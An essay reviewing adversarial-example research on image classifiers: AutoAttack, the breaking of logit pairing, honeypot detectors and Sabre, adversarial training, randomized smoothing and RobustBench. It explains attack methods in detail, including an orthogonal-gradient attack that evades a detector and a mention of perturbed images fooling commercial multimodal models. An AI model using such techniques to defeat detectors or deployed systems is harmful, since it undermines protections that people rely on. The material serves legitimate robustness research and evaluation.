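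The main alternative at the time was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had designed to run on any classifier without adjustment. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one is a black-box attack based on random search. One of the PGD versions uses a ratio loss, which divides one difference between logits by another. Multiplying every logit by 100 therefore has no effect on the loss, which matters for defenses with unusually large logits. Against the defense with a new training loss, PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, and PGD with the ratio loss left 0%.

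Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, and they did not study any of the defenses individually. For all but one model, they found lower accuracy than the designers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. They believed that even designers who tried to follow the published guidelines often got their evaluations wrong because no reliable automatic procedure existed.

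AutoAttack and the hand-designed attacks were both tested on four of the defenses, and neither was always better. On k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50%, while the hand-designed attack reduced it to 0.16%. On ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 26.3%, lower than the 32% that Tramèr and colleagues had reached, although the two teams may have attacked different trained models. AutoAttack also couldn't be used directly on defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples, and five of the thirteen do this in some form.

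One reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a hand-designed attack, since slightly modified versions of PGD had broken several. The paper gives no count. Ensemble diversity clearly didn't need a hand-designed attack, and neither did the defense with a new training loss, which AutoAttack broke completely. But it is hard to see how an automatic tool of that time could have found the trick of searching along a line between two images.

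The no-free-lunch argument rules out a fixed attack that works against every possible defense, but an automatic attack could still work against most published defenses. Croce and Hein claimed only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defense, which is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues wrote. However, designers may treat the minimum as sufficient. If everyone uses the same tool, the defenses that look best will include some that happen to defeat the tool, and someone will still have to examine those by hand. Later researchers also automated the choice and combination of attacks, for example in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), but that method builds its ensembles from existing attacks.

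## How authors answered a break

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered them the attack code or the adversarial examples so they could check the results. Every team confirmed the attacks except one, which never replied.

Designers who accept that an attack works can still say that the attackers tested the wrong model, or change the defense so that the attack no longer applies. Designers gave both responses in the disputes over adversarial logit pairing, honeypots and a defense called Sabre. A changed defense needs to be attacked again, because the old break provides little evidence about whether the new version works.

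### Adversarial logit pairing

In early 2018, adversarial training was the defense that had best survived attack, but nobody had yet made Mądry's version of it work on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, did so with 53 graphics processors and about six days of training. They then added an idea of their own. Adversarial training teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its altered copy are both cats, but not that they are the same photograph. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when the network treats the two differently:

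$$J + \lambda \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\left(z(x_i), z(\tilde{x}_i)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the usual loss for adversarial training, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered copy of image $x_i$, $D$ measures the distance between two sets of logits, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 8 and 2 on the original and 5 and 4 on the copy. If $D$ is the sum of squared differences, the penalty is $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$, even though the network labels both images "cat". Training then pushes the two sets of logits closer together.

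Kannan and colleagues reported that their defense had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against a white-box attacker aiming for a particular wrong label with a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They began with the designers' evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps of a standard PGD attack, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When the attack aimed for any wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Logit pairing had made the loss bumpier around some images, so the attack needed more steps,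 but it did not have to be adapted to the defense.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the network's training. Mądry's method trains on the altered images that raise the loss most, but Kannan and colleagues had also trained on unaltered images, and had designed their adversarial examples to produce particular wrong labels. A network that resists attacks aimed at one label may still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at another.

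In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the numbers in their paper came from different networks, which they hadn't released and were investigating. That may well have been true, but nobody outside the team could check it. The re-evaluation therefore refuted the claim for the released network, and it left the 27.9% figure without independent support but did not disprove it.

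Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave the defense a fairer test. They pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one network, for which Kannan and colleagues had combined logit pairing with ordinary training on unaltered images. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining it with training on an equal mixture of unaltered and adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks both ways on three data sets and attacked them using PGD with more and larger steps and up to 10,000 random restarts.

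They also attacked another network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under a ten-step attack to 3.6%. Two variants that needed less computation did just as badly. One of them, logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits, appeared to give 70.6% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with the usual settings. More and larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts to 5.0%.

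Logit pairing combined with adversarial training resisted attacks better. The table gives accuracy under the strongest PGD attack in each case, with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two data sets.

| Training images | Logit pairing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half adversarial | No | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial | Yes | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
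| All adversarial | No | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial | Yes | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Pairing added about two to four percentage points with the mixture that the designers recommended. It gave no consistent gain when all the training images were adversarial, and on Tiny ImageNet, training only on adversarial images without pairing did better than the recommended mixture with pairing. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gains were real robustness or only a loss that was harder to search. Either way, the gains were far smaller than the jump from 3.9% to 27.9% that had made the method look important.

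### Honeypots

Most detectors look for a feature that adversarial examples happen to share. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tried to create such a feature deliberately. For each label, they chose a faint pattern, called a trapdoor, and trained the network to give that label to any image containing it. An attacker who uses gradient descent to reach the label should find this artificial weakness before a natural one.

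If that happens, the altered image should produce internal values $g(x)$ similar to those of images that contain the trapdoor. The designers recorded the average of those values, the signature $S$, and flagged an image if

$$\frac{g(x) \cdot S}{\|g(x)\|\,\|S\|} > \phi$$

The left side, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Against six existing attacks, the detector caught at least 93.8% of adversarial examples with a 5% false-alarm rate. The designers had also tried several adaptive attacks, and none had worked well.

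CCS, a leading computer security conference, had already accepted the honeypots paper when Carlini offered to test the defense. The designers gave him early access to their code. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) measured the result by the detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one. Guessing gives 0.5. The designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes 6.3 times larger.

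Carlini's first attack maximized the classification loss minus a weighted penalty for resembling the signature. It reduced the AUC to 0.46. The designers had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference. He had to tune the weight by hand (5 was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked), so the designers may have failed partly because they chose a bad weight.

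A fixed weight also wastes effort, because the attack may go on raising the classification loss after the label is already wrong. In his second attack, Carlini took one kind of step at a time. While the label was still correct, he raised the classification loss, and once it was wrong, he reduced the resemblance to the signature. The two kinds of step tended to undo each other. He therefore took the gradient of the classification loss, $g_x$, and removed the part that would affect detection, using the gradient of the similarity, $g_d$:

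$$g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d$$

Suppose an image has two pixel values, $g_x$ is (3, 4) and $g_d$ is (1, 0). Raising the first value would make the image easier to detect, so the attack uses (0, 4), which changes only the second. (Carlini's printed formula divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths, which gives this result only if the lengths are equal.) With the designers' own perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack lowered the detector's AUC to 0.02, meaning the detector almost always scored natural images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught no adversarial examples.

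Shan and colleagues had also claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network but not the signature. This threat model is narrower, and reasonable if the signature can serve as a key. They noted that the owner could replace the trapdoor and the detector if an attacker obtained them. But an attacker can estimate the signature by making ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their internal values, because the defense is designed to make those values resemble the signature. Carlini substituted this estimate for the real signature, and the defense failed under the narrower threat model too.

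The work took him two and a half hours from first opening the code, and he published a recording of every keystroke. He was disappointed that so little had been necessary. He wrote that breaking a defense with a new kind of attack can teach researchers something general, but breaking one with gradient descent mostly shows that one particular idea doesn't work.

Shan and colleagues described two of Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper, in a section with his name in the heading, and wrote that both "effectively break" the basic defense. The attacks ran for as many as 10,000 steps, which Shan and colleagues considered reasonable for an attacker. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, had relied on the amount of computation an attack would require to protect their randomized defense.

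They then proposed two changes. One was to compute the signature from a random 5% of the neurons, which the defender could keep switching. On MNIST, this reduced the success rate of the attack that had access to the signature from nearly 90% to 40%. The other change, using several trapdoors for each label, made little difference to that attack. With both changes, the attack that relied on an estimate of the signature succeeded just under 40% of the time.

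Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and wrote that much more work was needed. The attack still succeeded two times in five on handwritten digits, which is serious damage, and nobody had yet designed one specifically for the amended defense. The paper's abstract is less frank than its later sections. It reports high detection accuracy against state-of-the-art attacks without mentioning that the basic version had been broken.

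Carlini had called his break partial because he hadn't analyzed the amended defense. The following year, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported an attack on a version that left a random sample of neurons out of the signature. The attack used CIFAR-10 and the original budget of 8/255. The attackers had converted the designers' trained networks to different software, which could have introduced an error, so they sent the designers their results. The designers confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded the detector.

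### Sabre

The most contentious exchange concerned Sabre, a defense accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, another leading security conference. On 6 May 2024, in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) wrote that the Sabre paper made mathematically impossible claims and that its own figures showed the evaluation had gone wrong. He found clear signs of gradient masking and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. When he corrected one line of the designers' code, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

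The Sabre bug was in the test, so repairing it removed the evidence that the defense had ever worked. With stochastic activation pruning, the error was instead in the attackers' copy of the defense.

Carlini had told Sabre's designers about the bug, and they responded with a new component that the accepted paper didn't describe and that contained a second bug. When he changed one more line, robust accuracy fell below baseline levels. After he put his analysis online, the designers changed the defense again. By 27 May, Carlini had published an attack on this version too, which worked by commenting out one line of code.

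Each of these changes may have been a sincere attempt to save the idea. But the published claim was about the first version, which the conference's reviewers had accepted. The designers were soon defending a system that no reviewer had seen, and even a successful repair would not have made the original results correct.

Carlini seems to have used the same defense as an example in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He showed a recording of himself running the code of a defense that had appeared at IEEE S&P earlier that year. The network labeled 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the designers' attack on part of the data set, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. The designers had offered an explanation in their paper, but Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction raised accuracy, following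 it in the other direction ought to lower it. He changed one character to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

He didn't name the defense in the talk, but it was probably Sabre, because the conference, the year and the kind of mistake all fit. Even so, the 5% shouldn't be listed with the results above as if it belonged to one of those three versions.

### Disclosure and what settled the disputes

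In all these cases, the attackers contacted the designers. Computer security researchers usually do this to give the owner of a system time to repair it before criminals learn about the flaw. In *Why I attack*, Carlini favors waiting to publish if the owner can patch the flaw, but publishing immediately if not, because telling a few people in private does no good when they can't do anything about it.

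This reasoning doesn't fit a research defense well. Designers can nearly always change their code, as Sabre's did twice in a few weeks, but that doesn't correct a claim that other researchers have already read and may be building on. Unless someone is using the defense to protect a real system, waiting for a repair protects nobody. A better reason to contact designers is that they know their defense and can catch the attacker's mistakes. That was why the designers' confirmation mattered for the converted honeypot networks, and presumably why Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their adversarial examples as well as their code.

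Confirmation alone didn't settle much. Kannan and colleagues confirmed the attack on adversarial logit pairing, but said in the same correspondence that it concerned the wrong networks. Engstrom and colleagues had published their evaluation code, so anyone who doubted that the released network had an accuracy of 0.6% under the stated attack and budget could recompute the number. The argument about the unreleased networks couldn't be settled this way because other researchers couldn't run them.

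The public repository mattered even more for Sabre. Carlini's first break corrected one line of the designers' code, so they couldn't blame the result on a faulty reconstruction of the defense, and anyone could make the same correction and run the test.

Whether a defense has been broken also depends on the version and the date. Carlini's attack, published in September 2020, broke the basic honeypot defense. Nobody published an attack on the amended defense until the following June. Before then, the main evidence for it was the designers' own preliminary test on MNIST. Schneier's client had been in a similar position with the fourth version of his cipher. Designers can amend a defense faster than outsiders can study it, so the latest version will often be unbroken only because nobody has attacked it yet.

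## The defenses that held

Adversarial training has survived a much longer test than the honeypot amendments did. In late 2017, Mądry and colleagues published the weights of two adversarially trained networks, and other researchers spent years attacking them. The attackers found some additional adversarial examples but never pushed accuracy far below what the designers had reported.

### Training against the worst case

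Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Suppose the loss on a photograph of a cat is 0.1, and the worst change within the budget raises it to 2.3. Ordinary training can lower the loss on this photograph only slightly further, but adversarial training still has to reduce the loss of 2.3. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains it. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed, whatever method the attacker used. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD.

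1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD on each image. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then repeat with the next batch. The network has now changed, so it needs new adversarial examples.

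Step 3 treats each altered image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the image as fixed if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the method seemed to work anyway, because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training did not work with every attack or every network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method and allowed large perturbations, it overfitted to that attack and had no robustness to PGD. When they trained a small network against PGD, it gave every image the same label, although the same network could learn to classify unaltered images well when trained only on them.

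Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network labeled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, and they called the second "still far from satisfactory". They had already run all five checks for masked gradients, and their claim held when Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018. But the claim was modest, since the network still got more than half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack.

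### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues also invited other researchers to attack their networks, in the *MNIST Challenge* (2017) and the *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017). At first they released the training code and the network design but kept the weights secret. Entrants emailed altered versions of the 10,000 test images. The organizers had published a digest of each secret file, a short fingerprint that let anyone check later that they hadn't swapped the network. They released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks.

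| Accuracy of the released network | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack without the weights | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Organizers' best white-box attack | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Best white-box entry from outside | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |
| AutoAttack (2020) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

The MNIST leaderboard came to list twelve white-box attacks from outsiders. After almost four years, the best of them fooled the network on only 162 more images out of 10,000 than the organizers' own attack. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell by three percentage points, so the original figure was a little too high.

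Because the files were fixed, nobody could dispute which network the attackers had tested, as Kannan and colleagues did with adversarial logit pairing. The designers also could not keep changing the defense, as Sabre's designers did. A leaderboard does not show how many people tried and gave up, but a dozen published attempts on one file is far more scrutiny than almost any other defense received.

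### Randomized smoothing

A defense that has survived every attack so far may still fail against a better one. A certified defense rules this out for changes up to a given size, with a mathematical proof that none of them alters the prediction. In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defense that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Others had proposed it and proved weaker guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible without further assumptions about the network.

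The method starts with any classifier $f$. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, many times over, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier $g$ then gives the same label for every image whose $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

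$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives about 1.28 for $p_A = 0.9$ and about −1.28 for $p_B = 0.1$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. Suppose there are only two labels, and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker moving the image in some direction does best if the boundary between the labels is a flat plane at right angles to that direction. For 90% of the noise to land on the "cat" side, the plane must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. Moving the image by 0.64 puts it exactly on the plane, where half of its noisy copies are labeled "cat". After any shorter move, "cat" is still the majority label. Every other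 $f$ with the same probabilities is at least as hard to fool.

The argument holds however $f$ works, so masked gradients can't inflate the result. It also shows that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ gets a different smoothed label.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and ensures only that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. It also covers only changes up to a certain $\ell_2$ size. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 0.012, or 3 brightness steps. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows 8 steps per value.

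The certificate also depends on sampling, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from noisy copies and used a cautious lower bound, so a certificate can be wrong, with a small probability that the user chooses. For example, if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that certifies a radius of about 1.23. Certifying a larger one takes more copies or more noise, and noise makes images harder to classify. This is visible in the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius:

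| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

These radii are small for such large images. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 color image moves each value by about a third of one brightness step.

### One test for every defense

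Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defenses couldn't yet compete with adversarial training against larger changes to CIFAR-10 images. Researchers therefore still had to compare most defenses by attacking them, and each team had been choosing its own attack and settings. AutoAttack gave them one attack with fixed settings.

Its versions of PGD start with a step size of twice the budget. In a 100-step run, they check progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They halve the step size and return to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. The search thus covers the whole allowed region at first and then concentrates on the most promising part.

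One version uses cross-entropy and the other the ratio loss. In its basic form, for an image with correct label $y$, the ratio loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first is correct, the loss is $-2/5$. It becomes positive only when a wrong label takes the lead.

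The other two components are included for defenses on which PGD gets stuck. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, targeting nine wrong labels in turn, and Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Square Attack was also the strongest component on all nine MNIST networks.

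AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of the 49 models without random components. That model's designers had reported 52.81% after running PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack reached 52.84%. Evidently, a team that tested its own defense that thoroughly could measure its accuracy correctly. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses, averaging 20 gradients per step as in EOT. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than ten percentage points in seven.

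Testing the networks with AutoAttack changed their ranking as well as their scores. Of the 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, seven had a higher reported robust accuracy than Mądry's network (47.04%) but did worse than it under AutoAttack. One of the seven fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. The highest-ranked networks all used some form of adversarial training, several with extra training data.

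For one MNIST network, an attack can be checked against a proof. The network's designers trained it for certification and proved that its accuracy was at least 93.32% under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of 10,000 images. This result is reassuring about AutoAttack, but only for a network whose designers weren't hiding its gradients.

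### RobustBench and the plateau

Later in 2020, Croce, Hein and several colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and described it in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. They argued that adaptive attacks are valuable but take too long and can't be standardized, and that a fixed attack can be accurate if the leaderboard restricts which models may enter. Its rules exclude models that make random choices or run an optimization loop on each input, which would rule out Defense-GAN and random resizing. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether such defenses can be broken.

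The organizers also accept better attacks from outsiders and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This affected MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an extra operation to an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, enough for first place. BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues had introduced six years earlier, reduced that to 73.10%, below the accuracy of the same network without the added operation.

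On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for a perturbation budget of 8/255 was a model from 2024, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 0% accuracy under attack and 94.78% on unaltered images.

Progress was faster at first. Mądry's 2017 network scores 44.04%, and a network from October 2020 scores 65.87%, about 22 percentage points higher. The next 8 points or so took until 2024, and nobody had improved on that result by April 2026. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that the trend up to 2020 had made him optimistic, and that extending it would have given something like 90% by the time of his talk. Instead, he said, "We plateaued." That is slightly too strong for the years from 2020 to 2024, but it describes the period since then well.

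Most of the later gains seem to come from scale. Two networks of the same design from October 2020 scored 65.87% with extra training data and 57.14% without it, while a smaller network with extra data scored 62.76%. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record in a study that used scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training, to look for the limits of robustness. Their network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's own training set. If that much more data adds only a few percentage points, the plateau is less surprising, although this does not explain why robustness needs so much data.

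Carlini suggested another possible reason, that the problem may be too hard when the attacker has complete access to the model and can change any pixel. But he pointed out that researchers had chosen this problem themselves, and that a five-year-old can recognize the images.

### What adversarial training costs

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The 2024 record network has nearly closed that gap, helped by a very large training set. On ImageNet, one adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests had 63.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 27.6% under attack, with changes to the images limited to half the size usually allowed on CIFAR-10.

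Training also takes much more computation. With Mądry's CIFAR-10 settings, each weight update needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the update itself, roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary update. With the MNIST settings, it needs about 41 times as much. The network usually has to be larger too, because separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

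Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of change it was trained on. The accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network fell sharply once the change to each pixel went a little beyond 0.3. Mądry and colleagues reported that the network also resisted $\ell_2$ changes as large as 4.5, but they tested this only with PGD, and a better attack might have found more adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues, citing other researchers' experiments, warned that training only on $\ell_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

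A real attacker doesn't have to start from a given photograph. Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) announced a contest that let attackers submit any image. If every human labeler agreed that an image showed a bicycle and the model confidently called it a bird, the attacker had broken the model. A network with the best robust accuracy on RobustBench can still fail this test, because the leaderboard tests only small changes to existing images.

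Small changes to an image can still fool deployed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models. The altered pictures also fooled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

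## What made the breaking possible

Anyone who attacked Mądry's CIFAR-10 network after December 2017 started with five advantages. The network was a published file that its designers couldn't change. They had specified a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a score to beat, 47.04% accuracy under their own best attack. The network had usable gradients, so searching for adversarial examples took little computation. And anyone who received the altered images could run them through the same network and count the mistakes.

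Most defenses lacked at least one of these conditions, and attackers broke many of those defenses anyway. The cases where a condition was missing show which conditions attackers needed and which only saved them work.

### Code and weights

Attackers could break a defense without its designers' code, but it took them much longer. Seven of the ten detectors and five of the nine ICLR defenses had no complete public code. According to a footnote in the 2019 evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues, the team that attacked the ICLR defenses spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking the rebuilt versions.

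That much work can easily put people off, because breaking a single defense brings an attacker little credit. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a study of automated attacks, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers don't usually count breaking one defense as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to describe a new kind of failure and show it in eight to thirteen defenses.

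When attackers rebuild a defense, it can also be unclear whether they broke the original. The faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning is the worst case, but the same paper contains a milder one. PixelDefend relied on a generative model called PixelCNN. Athalye and colleagues used a later version, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available, and converted its output to the form PixelDefend needed. This probably made little difference, since their attack did not differentiate through the generative model, but the 9% accuracy they reported is for a close variant of PixelDefend.

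The 2019 guide recommended treating the source code as the definitive description of a defense, because an eight-page conference paper often can't specify every detail. It also recommended that designers release the exact trained network used for the paper's results. Kannan and colleagues had released networks other than the ones used in their paper, so the dispute over adversarial logit pairing was never fully resolved.

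Attackers needed the defense to stay the same while they worked on it, but Sabre changed. They can study a fixed description almost as well as fixed code. Athalye and colleagues compared the last adaptive attack in an evaluation to testing a model on unseen data. The result counts only if the designers change nothing afterwards.

### A claim with a number

Athalye and colleagues gave an example of a complete claim, that a defense has 90% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. An attacker who finds adversarial examples for 15% of the images within that limit has refuted the claim, even though the defense still works on most images.

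Several of the 2020 results depended on this. The accuracy of one version of asymmetrical adversarial training fell from 55% to 37%, which is still far better than an undefended network's. That result wouldn't have contradicted a claim that the method merely improved robustness.

Without a numerical limit on how much an input can be changed, attackers can still show that a defense is useless, but partial failures become a matter of opinion. Carlini and Wagner set no such limit when they attacked the ten detectors. They could still show that some detectors made almost no difference, but for the dropout detector they could only offer their judgment that it was not completely broken.

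A designer can also avoid refutation by claiming very little, as the designers of cascade adversarial training did. So designers who made bold, exact claims were the easiest to embarrass, although they gave other researchers the most to test.

### A bound on the attacker

Without a threat model, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

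Designers who claim that their classifier resists adversarial examples must state in advance how much an attacker may change the input, a limit called the budget, or the claim can't be usefully tested. Suppose they state no budget, and an attacker covers most of a cat photograph with a picture of a dog. The classifier answers "dog". If the claim covers changes this large, it is false for every classifier. If the designers reply that they meant smaller changes, without saying how small, they can give the same reply to every later attack, and no experiment can contradict them.

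A stated budget also limits the attacker, since an attack that exceeds it doesn't count as a break. For example, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, went outside the stated budget when they attacked Mądry's MNIST network by altering only the background of each digit. They left alone every pixel within two steps of a bright one and changed the rest as much as they liked. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

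These changes were far larger than the limit of 0.3 per pixel, so they didn't disprove the designers' claim. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that nobody had broken the defense under its own rules, despite many attempts, and used the background attack to criticize those rules.

This condition comes closer to being indispensable than any of the earlier ones. But the bound need not be the same for every defense. Attackers in 2018 and 2020 used whatever bound each defense's team had chosen. A common bound became necessary only when researchers wanted to rank defenses, as the leaderboards built on AutoAttack do.

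### Cheap trials

A gradient shows the attacker how to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Getting the same information by changing one value at a time and comparing the outputs would take more than 3,000 runs of the network for every step. This is the main reason attacks on image classifiers are so fast.

Yet many of the broken defenses had no useful gradients, in some cases because their designers had deliberately removed them. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients using smooth approximations of the parts that lacked useful ones. Tramèr and colleagues estimated gradients for k-Winners-Take-All from two million noisy copies of each image. The 2019 guide also recommended attacks that use only the label the network outputs. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it toward the original in small random steps,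 keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. According to the guide, it often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but it needs many more queries to the network.

So attackers could break a defense that wasn't differentiable if they could make a great many attempts quickly and get some signal after each one about whether they were closer. They could do this because they had the network on their own computers, where a failed attempt wasted only a fraction of a second. An attacker on the internet may not get many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they tried to upload a forbidden picture. The two million noisy images would be no use against such a site.

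### Results that anyone can check

Once an attacker has produced an altered image, anyone with the network can check the break by measuring the image's distance from the original and running the classifier on it. Finding the worst possible change is much harder. Gilmer and colleagues noted that computing a network's exact robustness within an $\ell_p$ budget is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as networks grow.

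The program also needs the correct label for each altered image. Because the budget keeps changes tiny, an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the program can copy the label from the original. Gilmer and colleagues called this label propagation, and observed that it is difficult to evaluate a classifier automatically where this method doesn't apply. Google's 2018 contest had no budget, so people had to judge each image.

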